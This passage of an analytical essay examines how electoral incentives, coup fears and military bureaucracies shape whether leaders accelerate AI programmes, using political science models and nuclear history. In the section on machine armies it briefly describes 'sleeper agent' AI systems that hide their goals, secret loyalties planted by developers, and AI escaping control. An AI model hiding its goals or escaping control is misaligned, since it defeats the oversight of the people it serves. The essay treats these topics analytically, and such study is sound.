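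Blame matters even more if a second country's racing adds to the danger. If the second racer lowers each country's payoff by a further 2, an unbiased leader does better to stay cautious while the rival races. But if she would face a political penalty of more than 0.4 for falling behind, she races too.

Baliga and colleagues tested their theory on militarised disputes between 1816 and 2000, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They classified countries by their Polity IV scores, which run from −10 to 10, and counted those scoring from −3 to 3 as limited democracies. Their main model covers 40,786 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year. It follows the same pairs over time, so geography or an old enmity cannot explain the result. A second model pools all pairs and compares them with each other. The table gives the results for each kind of pair relative to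 a pair of limited democracies, with the main model's coefficients converted into odds.

| Pair of governments | Odds of a dispute, main model | Yearly probability of a dispute, pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Two dictatorships | 44% lower | 59% lower |
| Limited democracy and dictatorship | 42% lower | 38% lower |
| Full democracy and dictatorship | 43% lower | 29% lower |
| Full democracy and limited democracy | 50% lower | 36% lower |
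| Two full democracies | 75% lower | 74% lower |

All of these differences except the 29 per cent are statistically significant at the usual levels. The absolute risks are small. In the pooled model, two limited democracies have a 0.17 per cent chance of a dispute in a typical year. The finding is strongest before the Second World War. Few countries counted as limited democracies in the decades after the war, so the results for that period are hard to interpret.

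The theory is weaker than the data. Baliga and colleagues assume that low costs of aggression are at least as common among citizens as high ones, that the median citizen leans towards peace, and that hawks outnumber doves. The first two assumptions together imply that doves outnumber hawks, which contradicts the third. Dropping the second assumption leaves the result about limited democracies intact but removes the model's explanation of why democracies are peaceful towards each other.

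In this scheme, a race between the United States and China is between a full democracy and a dictatorship. Baliga and colleagues find that full democracies react more sharply than dictatorships when the other country stops being a full democracy. If it becomes a dictatorship, the yearly chance of a dispute rises by 0.13 to 0.34 percentage points more for a full democracy than for a dictatorship, depending on the model. An American president may therefore have good electoral reasons to race if voters think China is racing.

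Voters' views of China depend partly on what politicians tell them. In 1960 the Democrats campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A president who tells the public otherwise will find restraint harder to defend later.

### Gambling by leaders who expect to lose

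Some leaders expect to lose office unless something dramatic happens. Suppose a crash AI programme has a 30 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough that keeps its sponsor in power, and otherwise ends her career. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of re-election would be foolish to try it, but a leader with a 10 per cent chance would triple her chance of staying in office.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace this behaviour to how citizens control their leaders. They treat foreign intervention as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has different aims and knows things the other cannot see. Citizens cannot tell whether a war looked sensible when it began, so they judge the executive by how it went. This deters reckless wars, but citizens sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult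 case. A leader who is losing a war may also continue it when a well-informed public would stop, because she would lose office if she stopped. According to Baliga and colleagues, German leaders in the First World War believed that signing a peace agreement would lead to their own demise.

An AI programme could trap its sponsor in the same way. A president who has promised to win the race, and then learns that the newest system is dangerous, may find that halting looks like defeat while continuing still offers some chance of success. The political scientist Sarah Croco argues, according to a summary on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, that the leaders most closely linked to the start of a war are the most likely to be punished if it ends badly, and so the most likely to keep fighting. A successor who did not launch the AI programme could stop it with less risk of punishment. Quiroz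 Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) argue that a leader responsible for a failing war can also blame and replace her ministers and then concede. A president who can blame and replace an AI adviser might therefore be safer halting the programme than one who runs it himself.

Downs and Rocke's analysis is formal, and the evidence that leaders gamble in practice is mixed. In the model in *Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts* (2001), leaders who want to be re-elected fight more often after recessions. If the leaders are partly benevolent, though, the extra conflicts may stay relatively small. American data from the Cold War fit this version. The data cover only one country over a few decades, but they suggest that leaders might take limited risks and still avoid the gravest ones.

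Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace Through Insecurity*, found that leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, the opposite of what the gambling theory predicts. Their result does not rule out gambling by a leader who is already in a crisis, which is the case that Downs and Rocke describe. A race that has been running for years may be closer to that case than to a crisis that a leader has yet to start.

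### What happens to leaders afterwards

Whether a gamble is worth taking also depends on how bad it is to lose. Baliga and colleagues assume that power is worth the same to every leader so that they can isolate the effect of institutions. They note that Alexandre Debs and H. E. Goemans argued in 2008 that the consequences of losing power differ across regimes, and found evidence that these consequences influence the probability of conflict. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, adds that leaders can lose office through ill health, in a regular way such as an election, or in an irregular way such as a coup, and that how they lose it significantly affects what happens to them next.

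In the race, if c = 2 and the rival is cautious, accelerating lowers the country's payoff by 0.4. Suppose its leader has a 10 per cent chance of keeping office if she stays cautious and a 30 per cent chance if she accelerates. Accelerating raises her chance by 20 points, so she does it if losing office would lower her own payoff by more than 2, since 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A leader who expects to write memoirs and give lectures may put that loss at 1 and stay cautious, while one who expects prison may put it at 5 and accelerate.

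Harsh treatment of former leaders also weakens the argument that the prospect of dying in a catastrophe restrains a leader. That argument depends on her being able to retire safely otherwise. If she expects her successors to kill her, she personally has much less to lose from a catastrophe, and is restrained mainly by her concern for other people. Warnings about AI risk are least likely to restrain a leader in this position, even if she believes them completely.

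In a later article, *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), Chiozza and Goemans examined how conflict and its outcome affect leaders' time in office. They found that political institutions shape what leaders gain and lose from conflict, and that leaders do not necessarily lose from war. Political scientists had assumed that war always leaves a unitary state worse off than a bargain would have, and Chiozza and Goemans warn against simply extending that assumption to leaders. Race models do something similar when they assign all of c to whoever decides.

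### Elections as a brake

Elections can slow an arms race even if voters are not especially peaceful. Garfinkel (1994), in *Domestic Politics and International Conflict*, models countries in which parties representing different groups of voters compete for power. In the model, uncertainty about who will win the next election lowers a country's military spending, whatever other countries spend. Other countries then have less reason to arm, and every country has more left for consumption. She suggests that democratic institutions could serve as an advance commitment that makes conflict between nations less severe. Her result is theoretical and comes with no empirical estimate.

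The effect makes sense because weapons bought today bring benefits later, when another party may be in power and may share them out among its own supporters. This is the reverse of the case in which credit comes early. If a leader has a 40 per cent chance of being in office to enjoy the prize, but would bear the costs in full immediately, her r is 0.4, and she stays cautious against a cautious rival as long as c is above 0.64. Which case fits AI depends on how much a lead is worth politically before AGI arrives. Garfinkel's restraint would apply to a secret, decade-long government project that was expected to yield nothing until its end, but less to a race that produces popular products and rising share prices every few months.

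Term limits offer a way to test whether the prospect of re-election restrains leaders, because they remove it on a fixed date. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014), in *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, combined data on term limits in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 with data on interstate conflicts. They conclude that accountability to voters is the main reason democracies rarely fight each other. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, report that the peace between two democracies disappears if at least one of them limits its executive's terms, and that in countries with a two-term limit, conflict is more likely in a leader's second term. They explain this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a leader in her last term has few future rounds left to care about.

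Caution in the many-round RAND model depends on the same concern for later rounds, so these findings are the closest thing to evidence for how leaders might behave in it. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and also found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts than those who could run again. If leaders started conflicts mainly to win votes, the pattern would be reversed. The findings may not carry over from military disputes to AI, because voters notice a war at once but may not notice that a government has quietly moved researchers from safety to speed.

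### Polls and the president

Elections can slow an AI race only if voters want it slower and leaders care what voters want. Polls suggest that many Americans are worried. Roussel and colleagues cite an October 2025 figure that 64 per cent of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite 2023 surveys in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause in AI development.

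Roussel and colleagues do not give the question wording or sample sizes behind these numbers, and both can change a result considerably on a subject that most people have thought about only briefly. The 64 per cent comes from polling by the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute. The paper says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the figure. But in that poll, from May 2023, 61 per cent saw AI as a risk to humanity, which is a different question, because people who think AI is dangerous may still want their own country to build it first.

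The 64 per cent also doesn't show what people would want if China carried on. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Any president who paused would face this argument at the next election. If most voters are like the median citizen in Baliga and colleagues' model, who prefers mutual peace but wants to match an aggressor, they could support a moratorium in a poll and still punish a president who adopted one alone.

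Roussel and colleagues cite government action that began in October 2023 as a response to concern about AI. That month President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to share the results of safety tests with the federal government. A month later 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of AI at Bletchley Park in England, and in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes. The timing fits their claim. However, they credit warnings from experts more than pressure from voters, and officials who had read the same research could have acted without either. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, with no obvious reason in the polls to do so. None of this shows that public opinion on AI has made a leader accept slower development. The better evidence that voters restrain leaders comes from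 the studies of term limits and concerns war.

Trump's statements in September 2026 firmly favoured speed. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". They cite a *New York Times* report of 14 September, whose headline said that he thought a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI. Later that month he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

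The president may be claiming credit for a lead and avoiding blame for losing it, but a president who sincerely thought the risk was small, or who put a very high value on beating China, would say the same things. He also differs from the leader with a 40 per cent chance of being in office when the harm occurs. The constitution bars him from a third term, so voters can punish his party but not him. The findings of Conconi and colleagues and of Zeigler and colleagues suggest that this makes him less likely than a first-term president to be restrained by the 64 per cent.

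## Leaders who fear coups

Leaders of stable democracies usually know when they might lose power. Many other leaders worry more about a coup, in which a small group of armed insiders seizes the state without warning. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015).

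A leader who fears a coup judges a weapon partly by who would control it. Her private gain from accelerating military AI, k, is positive if the AI would protect her from her own officers and negative if someone might turn it against her.

### Coup-proofing and its price

In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) defines the term as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup, and studies Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in November 1970, was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

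All three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same religious group. They built and funded a parallel army beside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. They also gave regular officers a good technical education. Quinlivan thinks this protected the regimes, because an officer who understands how much force he would need to defeat the parallel army also understands how many people he would have to trust with the plot.

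Coup-proofing weakened these countries in war. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt put them in the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria kept them out of the divisions that made the first assault, when it had the advantage of surprise, and gave them to two other divisions and Asad's Republican Guards. The guards seem to have lost much of their T-62 force in one attack on the third day. Syria had a military reason to hold tanks back, since it hoped to use them to exploit a breakthrough. But both Syria and Iraq always modernised their parallel forces first, which suggests that they were also preparing for enemies at home.

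Loyal people are also scarce. The Alawites, the religious minority on which Asad relied, made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 for every 1,000 people in the country. Keeping order by force during an internal conflict can take 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. A large field army needs so many men that a regime has to arm communities it does not trust.

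Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) looks for the same trade-off in how armies promote, train, command and inform their officers. Her *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) describes two ideal types.

| Practice | Army organised for war | Army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit | By loyalty, and proven skill in battle can harm a career |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in large units as well as small ones | Restricted, especially near the capital |
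| Command | Clear and largely decentralised | Centralised, with commanders often moved between posts |
| Information | Shared widely | Restricted between units and distorted on its way up |

Talmadge disagrees with Quinlivan about training. She argues that regimes afraid of coups limit their officers' expertise, because skilled officers are more dangerous to them. Her comparison of North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975 supports her theory, but she calls it only a "plausibility probe". She also cites the Soviet Union between 1937 and 1941, when Stalin's policies weakened his army. He moved towards the practices in the middle column only as Nazi Germany became the greatest threat to his rule.

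According to Talmadge, regimes usually put coups ahead of foreign enemies because a war or an insurgency tends to leave time to correct a mistake and a successful coup does not. Protection against coups is never complete. She cites Erica De Bruin's finding that counterweights to the army reduce the share of coup attempts that succeed but not the number of attempts. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time but that the general risk of a coup remains high. A ruler who has survived for decades may therefore still have a strong interest in a new kind of protection.

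### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and usually conclude that a ruler who faces a serious foreign threat must accept a higher risk of a coup. Using a simple model of the dilemma, McMahon and Slantchev found that this conclusion does not follow.

In the model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The army's strength, S, is his competence multiplied by those resources, measured against a palace guard with a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1). Whoever then holds power must still face an outside threat, T, which the army defeats with probability S/(S + T). The general gets b if he stays loyal and the army wins, 1 if he takes power and wins, and 0 if he is defeated. Attempting a coup costs him g. He stays loyal if

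b × S/(S + T) ≥ S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − g.

The table works this out for b = 0.4 and g = 0.1, with two possible armies and two possible threats.

| Army's strength | Outside threat | Value of loyalty to the general | Value of a coup to the general | Army's chance of defeating the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2 | 0.178 | 0.174 | 44% |
| 1.6 | 6 | 0.084 | 0.030 | 21% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.297 | 56% |
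| 2.5 | 6 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 29% |

The stronger army attempts a coup when the threat is small and stays loyal when the threat is large, because a general who seizes power inherits the war, and a dangerous enemy makes ruling less attractive. If the ruler and the general both know how large the threat is, no coup happens in the model's equilibrium. The ruler picks the most competent general she can find, preferably from a group that does well under her rule, and limits his resources if necessary.

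Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the leader does. If she expects a threat of 6 and gives him an army of 2.5, he will stage a coup if the threat is actually 2. If she gives him an army of only 1.6, he stays loyal whether the threat is 6 or 2, but her chance of defeating the larger threat drops from 29 to 21 per cent.

McMahon and Slantchev assume that the same resources are equally useful in a coup and in a war. They admit that this assumption fits submarines and fighter jets badly. It may fit advanced AI better, since a system that could plan operations and direct large numbers of robots would be useful for either a coup or a war.

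### Loyalty against competence

The ruler also has to decide whom to put in charge. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, published in 2011 by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this choice. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a vizier can betray the dictator to an enemy. A competent vizier is better at judging the enemy's strength, and so at telling when betrayal would be worthwhile. The dictator may therefore prefer a less competent vizier, who is also cheaper to keep loyal, although a complete fool would waste the dictator's money on enemies who pose no danger.

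McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in this model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat the enemy. If it does help defeat the enemy, they argue, a ruler does better to hire the best general available and give him a smaller army, because she has to pay for weapons but not for skill. They support this with the careers of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran-Iraq War. Talmadge counts Iraq under much of Saddam's rule among the regimes that put coup prevention first, so Iraq serves as evidence for both sides. McMahon and Slantchev's argument also depends on the ruler controlling exactly how much force a general has. If she can't, an untalented general may be the safer choice.

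A later model by Egorov and Sonin adds repression, which reduces the threat to the ruler but makes losing power worse for her. She therefore gives still more weight to loyalty and makes worse decisions. If AI makes repression easier, a dictator could end up with more obedient advisers who are less able to tell her that an AI programme is dangerous. This last point is an inference from the model, which does not include AI.

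### Machines that need no soldiers' consent

An ambitious general may betray a ruler and a mediocre one may lose her a war, but a machine might be highly competent and have no ambition. Roff (2016), on the *Duck of Minerva* blog, argued that authoritarian rulers would want autonomous weapons for this reason, and mainly for use at home. Roff starts from the theory that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in power. Police officers and soldiers want pay and status, and they can change their minds about whom to support. A ruler who could automate repression would need to satisfy fewer of them, and could frighten the rest of the coalition into supporting her.

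Roff considers the objection that every ruler needs institutions full of people. She answers that every system of oppression so far has depended on human beings, so the past is a poor guide to one that did not. She concedes that people might eventually rise up against it anyway. She presents her argument as hypothetical and offers no data. Even partial automation could matter, because a force that needed a tenth as many people could draw all of them from a trusted minority like the Alawites.

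Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to democracies and to AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons design. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI could replace these people with systems that obey one person. Heads of state have reason to want such systems even if they do not plan to seize power, because obedient staff help them pursue their other goals. Davidson and his colleagues do not think that AI will be loyal to leaders by default, and they expect pressure for military systems to follow the law, but they worry that a crisis with a rival would weaken that pressure.

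Part of the ruler's gain would also benefit her country. In the example above, she feared her general and so kept the army at a strength of 1.6, which gave it a 44 per cent chance against the smaller threat. With machines she trusted, she could build an army of 6 and raise that chance to 75 per cent. The rest of the gain is hers alone, and it may harm her citizens, because the machines would replace soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order.

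### When somebody else might control the machines

The same ruler has reason to fear a machine army if she can't be sure whom it obeys. An officer might hold the access codes, or the engineers who built it might have given it secret instructions. Forethought calls such hidden instructions a secret loyalty and thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely source. Researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Detecting such goals could be very difficult, especially for a government that knows much less about the technology than its supplier. Forethought focuses on the threat to citizens and constitutions, but a dictator who buys weapons abroad would have the same problem. The system might also escape everyone's control.

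How much this fear would slow her down depends on the rival. Suppose that losing power by force would cost her 5 on the scale of the running example. Accelerating would cut her chance of being overthrown by 20 percentage points if the machines obey her and raise it by 50 if somebody else controls them. If q is the chance that somebody else does, her private gain is

k = 5 × (0.2 − 0.7q).

With c = 2, she accelerates against a cautious rival if k is above 0.4, and against a racing rival if k is above −1.6. The table's second row repeats the calculation for a leader who expects her successors to kill her and puts the loss at 20.

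| Cost of losing power by force | Accelerates against a cautious rival if q is below | Accelerates against a racing rival if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 74% |
| 20 | 26% | 40% |

The first leader becomes cautious quite easily if her rival is cautious. If her rival races, she holds back only if she thinks there is at least about a 75 per cent chance that somebody else would control the machines. The second leader has more to gain from loyal machines and more to fear from disloyal ones, so a 40 per cent chance is enough to make her hold back even if her rival races. These numbers are illustrative.

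She could also accelerate but keep the results from the regular army, as Syria did with its tanks. The most capable AI would go to the presidential guard and the security agencies, and units on the border would get older systems or none. Her country would face the full risk of disaster from racing but get only part of the military advantage.

### Safe for the state, loyal to the ruler

A system is safe for the state if it works as intended and stays under lawful control. It is loyal to the ruler if it obeys her even when her orders are illegal. A drone swarm that carries out any order from the president but cannot tell a bus from a tank is loyal but unsafe. An air-defence system that never mistakes an airliner for a bomber and refuses orders from outside the legal chain of command is safe, but of little use to a president who wants to stay in office illegally.

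Testing for malfunctions, or for hidden loyalty to a supplier or a foreign power, serves both aims. The ruler may pay for more of this testing than a secure leader would. But independent testers who search for hidden loyalties could also discover that the AI is loyal to her, so she has reason to keep the work among people she trusts, who may not be the best testers. A programme could therefore spend heavily on checking its AI without reducing c much.

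Ordinary tests would also miss some dangers. Forethought describes hypothetical military robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for what to do when the two conflict. These robots might behave perfectly in every exercise and still carry out an illegal order.

Human control of military AI serves the state when several people, answerable to the law, can question an order or stop the system. A leader who fears a coup sees each of those people as a possible conspirator, so she wants to be the only one in control. Coup-proofing divides military force so that no general commands enough of it to take over. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, which would limit the ruler in the same way.

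### Dictators and nuclear weapons

The closest evidence on whether insecure leaders want dangerous technology more than others do comes from nuclear programmes. Researchers comparing democracies with non-democracies had repeatedly found that regime type made little or no difference to whether a state pursued nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that this comparison groups very different dictatorships together. In their account, leaders of personalist regimes, in which one individual dominates both the army and the state, are particularly likely to see nuclear weapons as a solution to their worries about regime security, and they face fewer constraints in pursuing them.

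These are two separate explanations. The leader may want the weapon more, so her private gain is larger, or nobody around her may be able to object, so the same private gain has more effect on policy. Researchers can observe which states started programmes, but they have to infer the motive.

Applying the finding to AI requires a further inference. Nuclear weapons protect a regime mainly against foreign enemies and are almost useless against its own officers, so a dictator might find loyal AI more attractive. But AI, unlike a warhead, could carry hidden instructions from its designer, which might make it less attractive.

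Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* notes that some dictators who sought them succeeded, some came close and others "failed spectacularly". Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq and Libya, observes that personalist leaders dominate decisions at the expense of formal state institutions. A badly run crash programme would bring a smaller gain in the RAND game. If accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent instead of 70, the expected gain falls from 1.6 to 0.4. At c = 2, the leader would then need a private gain above 1.6 to race against a cautious rival, and if the leader did race, the country would lose 1.6 instead of 0.4.

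Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that states may be more willing to use risky forms of autonomy if they fear that an enemy could destroy their ability to retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to make sure that it could strike back after an attack had killed its leaders, although it left the final step to officers in a bunker. This argument concerns threats from abroad. It could be extended to domestic fears, since a ruler who doubted that her officers would obey a launch order might want to remove them from that final step, but Horowitz and his colleagues did not observe this.

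### Party control and military AI in China

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders. By Talmadge's reasoning, this should not make the leadership especially afraid of a coup, because she expects single-party states with strong institutions to be about as safe from coups as stable democracies. She thinks China's conduct in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 fits that view.

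Recent events are harder to interpret. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. Officials cited violations of discipline and law. Corruption alone could explain both cases, and outsiders cannot tell whether it or fear of a coup mattered more to Xi Jinping.

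Research on the Chinese military could support opposite predictions about its use of AI. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) raised the possibility that an army with a centralised command culture, and doubts about the quality of its own officers, would rely on automation more heavily than the American military does. Timothy Heath of RAND argued in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025) that the army's main purpose is still to uphold Party rule rather than to prepare for war. Heath was writing about readiness for war in general, but if he is right, the Party might accept slow or awkward military AI as long as it could be sure who controlled it.

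Outside suppliers complicate that control. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that civilian companies and universities were winning them alongside traditional state-owned defence firms. This suggests that worry about outside suppliers has not stopped the army from using them, but it does not show what access those suppliers have to the finished systems.

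The clearest public commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. A leader would agree to this whether he worried about accidents or wanted to keep the decision in his own hands.

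## Military services and prestige programmes

Few armed forces try to overthrow their government, but all want something from it. An army, navy or air force employs officers for whole careers, competes with the other services for money, and has firm views about which kind of fighting matters most. A leader deciding whether to accelerate an AI programme usually chooses between options the services have drawn up, then depends on them to carry out the choice.

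### What services want

Morton Halperin, a political scientist who had worked in the Pentagon, described the interests of military services in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). Career officers tend to believe that a strong service is good for the country, so they can argue sincerely for their own budget. Halperin thought that each organisation has an "essence", meaning its dominant group's view of its main mission and the people and equipment it needs. The essence of the US Air Force in the 1950s was pilots flying bombers to the Soviet Union. Officers fight hard for the core mission and often neglect the rest. Halperin also thought they would often accept less money if they could control how to spend it.

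A military service can therefore gain or lose from a new weapon regardless of whether the country benefits. The US Air Force gave long-range missiles a low priority in the early 1950s, partly because they competed with bombers, and began a crash programme in 1954 only after pressure from civilian officials and scientists. Many admirals were unenthusiastic about Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines, because they feared that the Navy would have to pay for it by building fewer ships. Both services later defended their missiles firmly.

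In the extended RAND game, a bigger budget for a military service counts as part of the private gain, k, because the service gets the money whether or not the country wins the race. If an officer believes his own service's weapon will decide the next war, his bias ratio, r, is higher because the first-mover advantage looks larger to him.

### Weapons and status

In 1996 the political scientist Scott Sagan published "Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?", which added two explanations to the usual one, security. The first is domestic politics, in which scientists, officers or politicians inside the state benefit from the bomb. The second is norms, in which governments want the bomb because they think a modern great power should have one.

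Sagan's main example of domestic politics as a motive was India's 1974 nuclear test. China had tested a bomb ten years earlier, so the Chinese threat does not explain the timing well. Indian nuclear scientists wanted a test, and Indira Gandhi, an unpopular prime minister, approved it after consulting a small circle of advisers. Her popularity rose after the test, and India did not test again until 1998. Sagan's example of status as a motive was France, whose leaders saw the bomb as proof that their country was still a great power.

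Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) applies the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption to states. Some spending impresses people because it is expensive, and Gilady counts aircraft carriers as an example. Thailand has had a carrier since 1997 but retired its last carrier jets in 2006.

The sponsors of a prestige programme benefit when other people see it work, so they care about its timing and size. Audiences cannot see a safety margin, so sponsors can trim it without losing status unless something goes wrong in public. States can also gain status through restraint. Sagan argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 changed what nuclear weapons stood for, and that this helped persuade Ukraine in the 1990s that it would gain more standing by giving up the Soviet weapons on its territory than by keeping them.

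### How a preference gets into a programme

A military service can put speed ahead of safety in the details of a programme, so it rarely has to argue for that choice openly. Its staff begin by writing the requirements, which set the range, speed and accuracy a weapon must have. A requirement that a drone swarm react within two seconds leaves no time for a person to approve each target, even if nobody has proposed abolishing human control.

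Officers decide which conditions the tests should cover and how many failures they will accept. A swarm that passed its tests on an empty desert range may never have been tested around civilian traffic. Officers also set the fielding date, and they have reason to make it early, because a weapon that already has crews, bases and spare parts is hard to cancel. Once the date is fixed, they respond to a bad test result by asking the leader for a waiver, and delay looks like the worse choice.

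In the RAND model, each state chooses between two predefined options, baseline and accelerated. Inside a government, earlier steps such as setting requirements determine what those options contain. A president could choose baseline and still get thin safety margins because a military service wrote them into the programme's requirements years before.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Stafford and colleagues cite them as a case of a state trading off military capability against safety. In the United States, several groups with different interests made that trade-off, and they disagreed.

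In December 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe. They found American bombs already loaded on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry to stop a foreign pilot from flying away with one. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the trip, took an interest in a coded lock being developed by engineers at Sandia, which, like Los Alamos, was a weapons laboratory. He helped persuade officials in Washington to adopt it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks cost about $23 million.

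The order did not cover weapons elsewhere, including the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran them, worried that in a war the codes might not reach the crews. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought he had made sure that the missiles had locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, asked him about the locks in 2004. According to Blair's article, reprinted in the blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), McNamara replied that he had personally seen to it that they were installed and that he regarded them as essential.

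Blair told him that SAC had set the locks to 00000000. The Air Force later denied this in a document prepared for Congress, and Blair (2015) published a rebuttal with extracts from the technical manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the eight code switches in the launch centre were normally set to zeros. The launch checklist included a step for turning the switch that enabled the missiles, but none for entering a different code. Blair adds that he and thousands of other crew members remember the switches also staying at zero during the launch procedure.

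Blair was a party to this dispute, but the strongest evidence for his main point comes from SAC's official history for 1977. It describes a plan to remove the enable code from the launch centres, ending each centre's "independent launch capability". New panels would accept only a code that arrived with the launch order. Before 1977, then, the crews had everything they needed to launch. The Air Force's denial may be literally defensible if the zeros were the switches' resting position rather than a code, but the crews could have launched either way.

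SAC had resisted a working lock for 15 years, but it installed one to save money. It wanted fewer launch officers, which meant that each would be on duty more often, so it planned to let one member of a two-person crew sleep during a shift. Having two people awake had been the main safeguard against an unauthorised launch, and SAC needed a technical safeguard to replace it.

The Navy kept its own arrangement for longer. In 1990 a panel of physicists advising Congress noted that a missile submarine's crew was not allowed to launch without an outside order, but was physically able to. The Navy's reason was that a submarine might lose contact with its commanders during a nuclear attack. This was a serious concern, but the arrangement also preserved the independence that submarine officers valued.

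The president chose locks for the weapons in Europe, the defence secretary thought he had chosen them for the Minuteman force, and SAC decided whether the Minuteman locks would have any effect. Race models would represent all this as one state choosing one level of safety.

### Safety refits and the weapons laboratories

Locks guard against unauthorised use of a weapon, but they do not protect it from fires and crashes, which can set off the chemical explosive in a warhead and scatter plutonium, or even cause a nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard requiring the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a million for each accident a warhead was exposed to.

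In 1972 Sandia developed a way to keep a nuclear weapon from detonating in an accident. Engineers put the parts that set off the weapon inside a sealed region with two "strong links", which close only when they receive a specific signal, one from an operator and the other from the weapon's motion in flight. Each link should fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so if they are independent, both should fail in fewer than one in a million. A "weak link" breaks in a fire before the strong links can fail, which disables the weapon. Chemists also produced an insensitive explosive that survives impacts at up to about 1,200 miles per hour, whereas the conventional kind can explode at about 100, but the insensitive explosive has only two-thirds as much energy for its weight.

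The new devices went into new weapons from 1977, but the old weapons stayed in service. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how Robert Peurifoy, a senior engineer at Sandia, spent years trying to get them modified or taken off alert, despite Air Force resistance. He worried most about the short-range attack missile, SRAM-A, which SAC kept loaded on bombers waiting beside runways. Fire from an engine start or a nearby aircraft crash could have engulfed the warheads.

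A military service may prefer new weapons to safety refits because it expects to bear only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that refitting a bomb would reduce the chance of a plutonium accident over its remaining life from 10 to 5 per cent, and that such an accident would cost the country $3 billion. The refit is worth $150 million to the country, which should want it even if the same factory capacity could have given the service $100 million worth of new weapons. But if the service expects to bear only a fifth of the cost of an accident, the refit is worth $30 million to the service, which will ask for the new weapons. The panel that Congress appointed in 1990 found that the refit programme had given priority to producing new weapons.

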